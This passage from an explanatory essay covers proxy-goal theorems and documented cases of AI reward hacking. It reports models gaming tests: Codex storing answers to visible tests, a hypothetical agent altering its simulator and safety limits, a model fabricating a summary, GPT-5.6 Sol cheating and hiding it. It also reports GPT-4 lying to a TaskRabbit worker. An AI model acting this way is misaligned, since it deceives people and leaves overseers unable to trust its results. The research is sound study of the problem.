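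At the start, the designers chose the two attributes most worth improving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the rate at which V rises with it, divided by the rate at which C does, which is roughly how much V people gain per unit of budget used on it. In the recommender, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). This is initially 0.25 for revenue and engagement and only 0.08 for diversity and well-being. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal. By (7, 7, 1, 1), diversity and well-being have seven times the sensitivity of revenue and engagement, but U still includes only revenue and engagement.

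A related theorem shows that V rises whenever U does if the goal contains the most sensitive attributes, the agent wastes nothing, and the world stays close enough to where it started. Designers who tested the recommender only in this early phase, until U reached 10, would see both numbers improve throughout, with no sign of the later fall.

### When the losses have no limit

The recommender loses less than two points of V overall because its attributes cannot fall below 0. A second theorem in the same paper gives the condition under which V can fall below any level. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of states that fit the budget and have V of at least u is *compact*, which means closed and bounded. Changing the state further and further in any one direction must then eventually exceed the budget or bring V below u.

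If this condition holds, then for any incomplete goal and any level u, V ends up at or below u, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The proof starts from the set of possible states with V of at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest U. Lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly in that state frees resources to raise a mentioned one. The new state has a higher U than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set and its V is below u. An agent that pushes U towards its maximum will eventually exceed the highest U in the set, and from then on V is below u.

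Conversely, if the condition fails, then for some incomplete goal the agent can push U as high as possible while V keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, V and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the effect on C of raising an attribute never becomes negligible. For example, a little more revenue is worth much less to a rich company than to a struggling one. A trade that was sensible at first therefore becomes a bad one if the agent repeats it for long enough.

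### How much does the model prove?

Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm when the floors are high. In Neth's example, x is happiness and y is beauty, neither can fall below 0, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. V is x + y and U is x alone. Maximizing U takes the world to about (4.25, 0), where V is 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where V was 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), where V was 4. Both cases meet the compactness condition.

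The recommender has the same feature. If its designers had found a way to measure diversity and set U = A + B + C, only well-being would have fallen to 0. The other three attributes would have settled at 5.77 each, giving a V of 17.3, below the best possible 20 but above the 16 that people started with.

The condition is too strong because it rules out any V that has a lower limit. It applies to the budget, which always allows attributes to go lower, but not to the floors. If V can never fall below some value, every state within the budget has at least that value, and the set of those states has no lower bound, so it is not compact. Neth shows this by using an S-shaped curve to map the values of x + y into the range from 0 to 1. The ranking of states and the agent's behaviour stay the same, but the condition now fails. Because the condition depends on the choice of scale, it cannot be the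 real explanation of the harm.

Neth proposes a replacement called *Actual Balance*, which requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. By the first theorem, maximizing U puts every unmentioned attribute at its floor, so if Actual Balance holds, an agent that finishes maximizing U leaves people worse off than they were. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might accept slightly less significant papers to get many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for work with no significance at all.

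Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. The recommender's starting state doesn't satisfy it, because V can still reach 17.3 with either diversity or well-being at 0. But maximizing A + B leaves people worse off, because it takes both to 0. It would be enough to require that every possible state with all the unmentioned attributes at their floors be worse than the starting state.

Whether real goals meet even this weaker condition depends on what they leave out. A very capable agent might raise the mentioned attributes so much that people would gladly accept some losses, such as giving up a pleasant hospital menu for a cure for cancer. But the agent runs down everything the goal omits that competes with it, and the outcome is unwanted if even one of those things is something people would not give up for any gain. The more an agent can affect, the more likely the goal is to omit something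 of that kind, such as people's freedom to refuse treatment.

The theorems also require the budget function C to rise with every attribute, so that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others. This is not true of attributes that help produce what the goal measures. If miserable users left the recommender's platform, for example, lower well-being would reduce revenue, so the agent would have a reason to protect users' well-being.

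The theorems also concern where the agent ends up, not how soon it gets there. Neth points out that predicting the speed of the decline would require further assumptions about how the agent optimizes. A recommender that stopped at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) would be past the best state but still have a V of 19.5.

### A goal that mentions everything

Neth calls goals that leave out some attributes *subset proxies* and points out that there are other kinds of proxy. A goal can include every attribute but combine them with too simple a formula, as when people add up two attributes because they don't know how to weigh them. A goal can also leave out everything people value and measure something they don't care about, because it usually goes along with something they do care about.

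Cross and colleagues, whose theorems about goals that are wrong in only a few states appeared in the previous section, have another theorem about whether the trouble would disappear if the designers listed every attribute. They assume that training has made U rise with every attribute that V rises with. They call such a goal a *tradeoff proxy* because it can disagree with V only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

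An agent with such a goal will raise any attribute it can raise without lowering another. It therefore heads for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where this is no longer possible. The theorem states that, when the attributes have upper and lower limits, for any level η there is a tradeoff proxy that is certain to bring expected V down to η or lower as the agent's optimizing power grows, if and only if some state on the frontier has a V of η or lower. Any point on the frontier, including the one people like least, can be the unique maximum of some goal that rises with every attribute.

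Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant. Its goal includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ingredients for many poor ones. At one extreme, it serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely. By the theorem, this extreme maximizes some goal that values both meals and satisfaction. Owners who trained the agent to value both, expecting a compromise, could still get a restaurant that satisfies no customers.

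In the recommender example, the theorem implies that a goal that values all four attributes can leave people with less than a goal that ignores two of them. The state (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier, because the agent could not raise anything else without cutting revenue, so some such goal would lead the agent there. V is 10 in that state, compared with 14.1 under the goal that ignored two attributes. But 10 is also the lowest V on this frontier, so a goal that values all four at least guarantees that the agent won't leave them all at 0.

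The theorem shows only that such a goal exists. How much harm a given mistake in the weights does depends on the shape of the frontier. The recommender's frontier is curved, so each extra unit of revenue requires giving up more of the other attributes than the last, which limits the harm to people from moderate mistakes. If U gave revenue twice its correct weight and weighted the other attributes correctly, V would settle at 18.9 out of a possible 20. At ten times the correct weight, V would be 12.8.

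A straight frontier gives no such protection. Suppose the restaurant has 10 units to divide between meals and satisfaction, which trade off one for one, and V is the product of the two amounts. The best division is 5 and 5, where V is 25. If U instead adds the two amounts but counts each unit of meals as 1.1, an even split scores 10.5 and all meals scores 11. The agent therefore puts everything into meals, and V is 0. A 10% difference in the weights is enough to cause this because each unit of satisfaction adds the same amount to U, however little satisfaction is left.

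Cross and colleagues also work out when a tradeoff proxy could bring about the worst state. That state would have to be on the frontier, and no attribute could be lowered there without raising another. They describe such worlds as possible but not very natural, since in most situations there is some way to make everything a little worse.

### When the goal counts a means as an end

A goal can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies goals that reward both what people want and a step towards it. In the opening example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may dislike vegetables and eat them only for her health, in which case she would prefer the assistant to find a healthier ice cream. If it concludes that she enjoys vegetables, it will cook more of them instead.

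Common methods of learning a goal from human choices make this mistake more likely. They treat a choice as evidence of how good a situation is in itself, but people also choose situations because of what they expect to happen next.

The paper uses a three-state model to show how much damage can follow. The *common state* is worth 0 per step. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the *instrumental goal*, which is worth −1 per step. There, the agent can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, which is worth a large amount M and sends the agent back to the common state. The agent maximizes V, the long-run average worth per step, by always moving on.

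With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that always moves on spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. V is therefore (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.1. Suppose U is correct about the common state and the terminal goal but gives the instrumental goal a score of 1.5 instead of −1. Under U, always moving on earns an average of (20 + 1.5)/17, or about 1.3 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.5. The agent that maximizes U therefore stays there forever, as it would with any score above 1.25, and V is −1, the worst average possible.

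In this case, U does include what people want and assigns it by far the highest score. The agent neglects it because time is also a limited resource, and each visit to the terminal goal requires a long wait in the common state.

The theorem covers smaller mistakes too. Let r be how good a state is in itself, and let W be how much better than average the future from that state will be if the agent behaves as well as it can. U conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale, U = (1 − β)r + βW. Even if β is small, the agent that maximizes U gets the worst possible V when M is large enough and ε is small enough, provided β stays above some fixed positive number.

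Marklund and colleagues prove this only for the three-state model, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for goals learned in practice. They expect similar trouble wherever people can't reach the really valuable states often and some other states, though poor in themselves, are easy to return to and lead to something good.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to fetch a key, and completing the level ends the game, so there is nothing more to earn. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a goal learned from people, and it climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder could fail in a similar way. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to seek successful minutes could repeat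 the one-minute exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and provide no more successes. Its developers would presumably notice and correct this, but the AI might then repeat some other step of the treatment.

### How much would the designers have to convey?

Each model so far has assumed a particular kind of mistake in U. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead asks how much information about V a goal must contain to be safe, whatever form its mistakes take. The paper studies *consequentialist* goals, which score only the outcome and not the actions that led to it. Designers want such goals when they don't know how to do the task themselves. For example, they can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing the cure.

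The paper judges harm against two baselines. The first is the best result to be expected from an agent that acts with no information about the world or about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves everyone else unaffected. The second is the best result to be expected from an extremely capable agent whose goal contains no information about V. If that goal were a random function of the robot's camera images, the agent might rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest. The paper assumes that the second baseline is much lower than the first, and it calls V catastrophic when V falls below a chosen threshold between them.

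A hypothetical coding agent maintains the software that runs a power grid. Its goal is to have few outages and to pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. This uses up the grid's safety margin, which the goal did not mention. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because the engineers would have rejected its code.

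The main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about V that a safe goal must contain:

bits ≥ D / p

For each outcome, a capable agent that tried to bring it about would have some chance of succeeding, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in. The highest of these averages is p. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and one that lands heads with probability equal to the value of the lower baseline plus half its standard deviation.

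For instance, if the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a safe goal must contain at least 4 million bits. The requirement grows as that chance shrinks because the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the goal has to identify many.

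Marklund and colleagues expect the amount of information needed in practice to be prohibitive. For the coding agent, an outcome is the full record of future requests, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the designers might need to specify millions or billions. Their conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. With the values above and a p of one in a billion, the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would fit on a phone. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if safe outcomes are so rare that identifying even one takes an enormous amount of information.

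The theorem also assumes that V at one outcome is independent of V at every other, and that V is unrelated to which outcomes the agent can reach. Under the first assumption, an agent that learned one blackout was terrible would learn nothing about a blackout the next day, whereas people and machine-learning systems both generalize far better than that.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. V is the same for every outcome in a group and independent between groups, and p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. The paper argues that this may not lower the minimum much, because similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together, which would leave p as small as before. This argument seems doubtful for broad groups. There is nearly always some way to keep a power grid running normally with nobody hurt, even if any exact sequence of events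 is very unlikely. If one such group were almost always attainable, p would be close to 1, and the minimum would fall to about D bits.

The paper's last theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. It applies when an agent with no information has several options that are equally good in expectation, some of which will in fact turn out better than others. In that case, however few bits the designers can convey, some goal within that limit, combined with some strength of search, gives a higher V than the uninformed baseline. The agent maximizes U minus a penalty for straying from the uninformed options, so it makes modest improvements instead of going to an extreme. The theorem does not specify how strong the search should be, and designers who could not measure V would have trouble finding out.

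## What have AI systems done when they met their stated goals?

The theorems in the last two sections describe agents that optimize a stated goal as fully as possible. Researchers have been observing real agents achieve flawed goals for much longer than these theorems have existed, and some have kept lists of the results.

In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a high numerical reward. The reward rose with the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) includes this among about 60 examples of systems satisfying the literal statement of a task without achieving its purpose. The paper's title is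 its name for this behaviour, which many later papers call *reward hacking*.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a similar collection of cases from simulated evolution. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), retells one of them. In 2001, Wilke and colleagues were studying how well small self-copying programs withstand mutations, and they wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. They put each new mutant in a separate test environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test environment by its inputs and to stop copying themselves there.

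Turning a block over is much easier than picking it up and stacking it, so even a weak learner would probably have found that solution first. The researchers had just chosen a poor reward. The self-copying programs are better evidence that a strong search selects unusual outcomes, because a program that detects a test would almost never arise from a few random mutations and presumably took many generations of selection.

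In general, a case supports the argument about strong search only if a weaker search for the same goal would have served people better, or at least misled them less. Krakovna and colleagues expect such cases. They write that if a reward is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker algorithm would miss, and the weaker one may then come closer to what the designer wanted.

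Krakovna and colleagues also point out that people welcome the same inventiveness when the goal is right. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move so strange that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. They put that move and the upturned block on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. In the terms used here, the two differ in how much of V the goal covered. AlphaGo's goal, like Deep Blue's, covered nearly all of it, while the height of a block's bottom face was a small part of what people wanted from the robot arm.

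### Cases that researchers reported themselves

Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases, including 16 new first-hand accounts, from the work of more than 100 researchers. They separate agents that exploited a flaw in the goal from those that exploited a weakness in their environment.

In a well-known example from 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as its reward. Players are supposed to finish ahead of the other boats, but they also earn points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

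People who get high scores when playing the game normally presumably also finish the race, so the score looked like a reasonable measure of racing. The agent probably would not have learned to circle if the targets had been somewhere else. The problem depended on the layout of the course, so nobody could have found it by reading the reward function alone.

In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell tried to use simulated evolution to design an *oscillator*, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. They withheld capacitors, the components that normally set the rhythm. Circuits scored well for producing any signal, repeating it 25,000 times a second, and keeping it steady. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver, amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. These waves were steady enough to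 score well over the two-thousandths of a second that the scoring process sampled. Dharna and colleagues class this as a weakness in the surroundings, though Bird and Layzell also blamed their scoring rule, which gave credit for amplifying noise.

In the game NetHack, a stronger search found an exploit that weaker ones had missed. The player of this 1987 game explores a dungeon full of monsters, and a standard task for AI agents is to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere on levels 4 to 9. Earlier methods often failed. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify what looked like progress and rewarded their agent for it along the way. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, more than any before it.

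The researchers found that the agent had met its goal of reaching the Oracle, a character in NetHack, by staying on the first level and hunting for a yellow mould. Eating the mould made the agent hallucinate, and a hallucinating player in NetHack sees every monster's appearance change at random each turn. Often a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. The researchers suspect that their method explored the game more deeply than earlier ones and so reached rarer parts of it.

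The stronger search did not make the outcome much worse here, since the earlier agents rarely reached the Oracle either. But their low scores accurately reflected that. The new agent wasn't looking for the Oracle, yet someone who saw only the success rates would have concluded that it was the best at finding it.

More ability can also make an agent less likely to use an exploit. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained agents to play the building game Minecraft and rewarded them for obtaining items. If a player clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without being made. This triggered the reward, but the item was useless. One agent learned to produce fake crafting tables this way, and then could not make a pickaxe, because that requires a real table. Another agent, which was better at the game, avoided this problem.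 It had first learned to imitate people's opening minutes of play, in which they nearly always build a real table. An agent that can reach the later rewards loses more reward than it gains by making a fake table.

In another case, a network had learned the flawed goal from people. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a language model to write text that a reward model would rate as positive in tone, and accidentally trained it too hard. Whatever story the researchers started, the language model steered it towards a wedding party. At least once, it broke off the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano thinks the reward model measured tone poorly and rated weddings as positive with much more confidence than other happy events, so weddings got the highest score however the story began. Training the model so hard on a flawed goal does seem to be responsible here, since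 with less training it would presumably still have written about other things.

Researchers contributed these cases because they were surprising. The collection leaves out agents that did roughly what everyone expected, so it can't show how often agents game their goals.

### Software that passes the tests its author can see

Researchers need a second score that the agent cannot see to measure how often a met goal fails to serve its purpose. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each small simulated world a hidden performance function of this kind. Some worlds tested whether agents avoid side effects, and others tested whether they game their rewards. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to study agents that write software.

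People who ask an agent for a large program usually can't read all the code it writes, so they rely on automated tests. SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to the core of an operating system of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that it can run as often as it likes. U is the share of visible tests that its program passes. The researchers use held-out tests, which the agent never sees, as a stand-in for V.

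The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database program, one visible test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group results, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification describes this kind of use, and the researchers have a reference program for every task that passes both sets of tests. An agent that does the whole job should therefore score the same on both.

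Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 trials with three agent programs. They paired Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, including versions of DeepSeek and Kimi. A search program repeatedly prompted each agent to improve the software. Nearly all of the resulting programs passed nearly all of the visible tests, but they often scored far lower on the held-out tests. Claude Code's programs scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on the search method.

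Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000 lines.

In one task, Codex had to write a *compiler*, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One run first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. Later in the same run, Codex used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for every visible test and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and output the stored answer. The search program kept this version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

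| Compiler | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler from earlier in the run | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% |

A developer who saw only the visible scores would prefer the table of answers to the genuine compiler, and would have trouble telling the table of answers from the compiler in the last row. If the search had stopped earlier, the developer would have had a poor compiler instead of a useless one. The search settled on the bad option because it compared more candidates, which makes this a small version of the hospital example.

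Claude's C Compiler is a separate project of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Its developers had tested it against a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, all of which it passed. It failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests, nearly all of them among the 61 that check whether a compiler rejects invalid code. The older suite contains only valid programs, so nothing in it rewarded the compiler for noticing a mistake. Nobody needs to suppose a clever exploit here. The tests left out part of the job, and so did the program. (The 83.3% may also be generous, since 150 of the held-out tests come from the suite that the developers had used.)

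Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two scores as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because an agent can fail held-out tests without having gamed the visible ones. When the researchers inspected the programs, they rarely found deliberate exploits such as the table of answers. Far more often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had produced.

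Two other results suggest that lack of ability explains much of the gap. First, stronger models had smaller gaps. Second, adding tests of combined features to the visible set did not consistently close the gap, as it should have if agents had been ignoring combinations only because the visible tests didn't cover them. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about 9 points. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several others it hardly moved, which suggests that the agents found the combinations too difficult.

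When an agent's software passes a test but doesn't work, the cause may be an ordinary error or an exploit of a flawed goal. The cause matters for predicting what happens as agents improve, because better agents should make fewer ordinary errors but may find more exploits. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether passing the test means the software works.

The evidence suggests, with some reservations, that longer searches can widen the gap between visible and hidden scores. In SpecBench, the typical gap did not close as a search went on, and the worst gaps often grew. An earlier version of the project, which used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, gave agents 100 steps to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the code by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of a whole training run that used it. The share of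 tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a better hidden score by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues think that the early steps capture most of the genuine gains and that later steps increasingly select exploits. However, some of the later gains may have been genuine but too small to matter, since faster code doesn't noticeably speed up a long training run that uses it only briefly.

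### When a shortcut is there for the taking

It is difficult to tell from SpecBench whether an agent could not do a task properly or chose not to. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studies the choice more directly, using eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. Most of the shortcuts are easy enough for weak models to take. The models had finished their training, so the tests show how they behave in use.

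In one setting, a customer service model is supposed to end every conversation by sending a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers compare how often it leaves out the link with friendly customers and with abusive ones. In another setting, a salesperson's assistant can reach the quarterly quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count. In a coding setting, one test has a wrong expected answer, so only code that reproduces the mistake can pass every test.

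In a data-entry setting, the file for one of the tasks is empty, and the model knows that the checking program looks only for an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it was supposed to summarize was missing, read the checking program, and then made up a summary.

Every leading model in the study gamed at least some tasks in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. All of these models now have successors, so the results are more useful as evidence about causes than as a ranking.

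The main suspected cause of this gaming is the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach models to reason through problems, often by rewarding answers that a program can check. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four openly available models with the earlier versions that developers had trained them from. In every pair, the version with more of this training gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. If the earlier version gamed 10% of its tasks, the later one would game between 13% and 27%. The 32% increase came from a pair whose earlier version had already learned from other models' written reasoning. The smallest increase among the other pairs was 56%.

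The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training had used coding problems, so the models may have learned to exploit tests there and then done the same in other settings. But the researchers couldn't inspect the training, and they don't know whether it had rewarded exploits. Part of the increase also reflects greater ability, because some of the earlier versions couldn't get far enough in the harder settings, such as data entry, to game them.

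Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed their tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed tasks at least as often with no reasoning. This is weak evidence against the idea that more search makes things worse, because the researchers had chosen shortcuts that a model could find without much searching.

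Some of the settings can also be read in more than one way. In one multiple-choice test, the model learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and it could reasonably take this as a hint about what the user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may be ambiguous in this way, but they reply that in most settings at least one model had a low rate, so it was possible to read them as intended.

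In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant the exploits themselves so that a program can record any use of them and no one has to judge each case. Models play text games such as Wordle and Battleship and can also open files on a simulated computer. In some games, a file contains the answer, or a bug in the game's code lets a player break the rules. In two-player games, a model may find a file with its opponent's private instructions, or one that lets it add text to what the opponent reads.

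Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games. In each run, a model played three games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. The rates below are the percentages of runs in which the model used an exploit at least once.

| Model | Reads the answer | Uses a bug | Reads the opponent's instructions | Adds to what the opponent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
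| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

A model's rate for one exploit is a poor guide to its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs less often than any other model and tampered with its opponent's input far more often than any other. Grok 4.1 Fast read the answer in more than half of its runs but never tampered. The smaller differences between models may be due to chance, because each model had only five runs per game. Each model's bug rate, for instance, comes from about 25 runs, so the difference between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast is a single run.

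Roth and colleagues also made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle and adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Most of the models they tested then used exploits more often. A model may play fairly in an easy test because it can win that way, so the test doesn't show what it will do when it can't win fairly.

A short test can mislead in the same way. In runs of ten Wordle games, three of the models often played several games before they first read the answer, and after that they nearly always did it again. A tester who watched only the first game or two would often have seen nothing wrong. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference.

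A model can open a file without meaning to cheat. The instructions for the main comparison told the models to follow the rules of the game but did not say which files they could open, and a model might look through them out of curiosity. A weak model might also trigger a bug by mistake. Roth and colleagues accept that they can't always tell whether a model meant to cheat. As evidence of intent, they cite repeated use of the same exploit and written reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them.

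### Three scoring rules and one model

Specification gaming also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

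METR detected what it calls cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test software, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done.

The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts, as the figures that R&D World reports show:

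| How METR scores a detected cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| By leaving it out | 71 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours |

The middle estimate has a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Leaving out the cheating attempts removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which affect the estimate most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

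The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 24, though both come from the same attempts by the same model. The highest comes closest to measuring how long a task can be before the model fails to produce a result that the scoring program accepts, so the rule behind it suits forecasts of only whether the model will achieve U. The lowest figure is more useful to people who want working software, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. METR can reclassify only the attempts in which it detects a shortcut, so any it missed would count as successes under all three rules.

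METR discloses at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. The review does not seem to have suppressed the main finding, which is unflattering to OpenAI, but readers can't tell whether it changed anything else.

### Effects outside the task

In most of the cases so far, the system failed at the task people wanted done, as when the boat did not finish its race and the compiler did not compile code. A system can also meet its goal the way people hoped but harm something else.

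Dharna and colleagues describe such a case from a *tokamak*, a machine that uses magnets to confine extremely hot gas, or plasma, for research on fusion power. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller to keep the plasma stable, which normally requires control systems that physicists spend years refining. The controller kept it stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. But it did so using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do it again because they feared the machine would eventually break.

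This was a side effect rather than specification gaming, because the plasma really was stable. No engineer would have used those coils, so nobody had thought to rule them out. The controller used them only because they helped, so the case doesn't show the further tendency Russell described, for a system to push such things to extremes. Once the physicists noticed the strain, the team easily fixed the problem by removing the controller's access to the coils and retraining it. The new controller kept the plasma stable without them.

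A side effect can also reach people who have nothing to do with the task. Dharna and colleagues retell another case in which the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself without human help. To do this, the model would have had to rent computers online, where websites often use visual puzzles to keep out automated programs.

When a CAPTCHA blocked GPT-4, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. In text the worker could not see, GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

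Someone who knew only the task could have predicted that GPT-4 would try to get past the puzzle, but not that it would lie to the worker. To predict the lie, they would also have needed to know how the model behaves when an honest answer might stop it from finishing its task.

The case is only weak evidence about strong search. The researchers supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring somebody, and one of them typed in the messages because GPT-4 could not browse the web. The Alignment Research Center concluded that the model was not reliable enough to copy itself. But the model itself chose to lie, and a model too weak to invent a believable excuse could not have deceived the worker this way.

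## What happens when bad solutions are forbidden one by one?

The tokamak controller in the last section was easy to correct: the team took away the coils it was misusing and retrained it. People who catch an agent meeting its goal in a harmful way will usually try something similar, forbidding that method and letting the agent carry on.

Suppose the hospital's agent plans to shorten the average wait by refusing all new patients, and the managers forbid it to refuse anyone. Keeping sick people off the list still shortens the wait, so the agent could return every referral because of a missing form, or publish a telephone number that nobody answers. Neither plan is literally a refusal, and both score almost as well as the forbidden one. The agent therefore switches to whichever of them scores highest, which is the nearest unblocked strategy.

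A ban's effect depends on how hard the agent searches. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100,000 possible plans turned patients away, and those 10 scored higher than all the others. Suppose the managers find nine of them and forbid each one.

| Plans compared | Chance of turning patients away, no bans | Chance with nine of the 10 plans banned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
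| 100,000 | 99.995% | 63% |
| Every plan, without exception | 100% | 100% |

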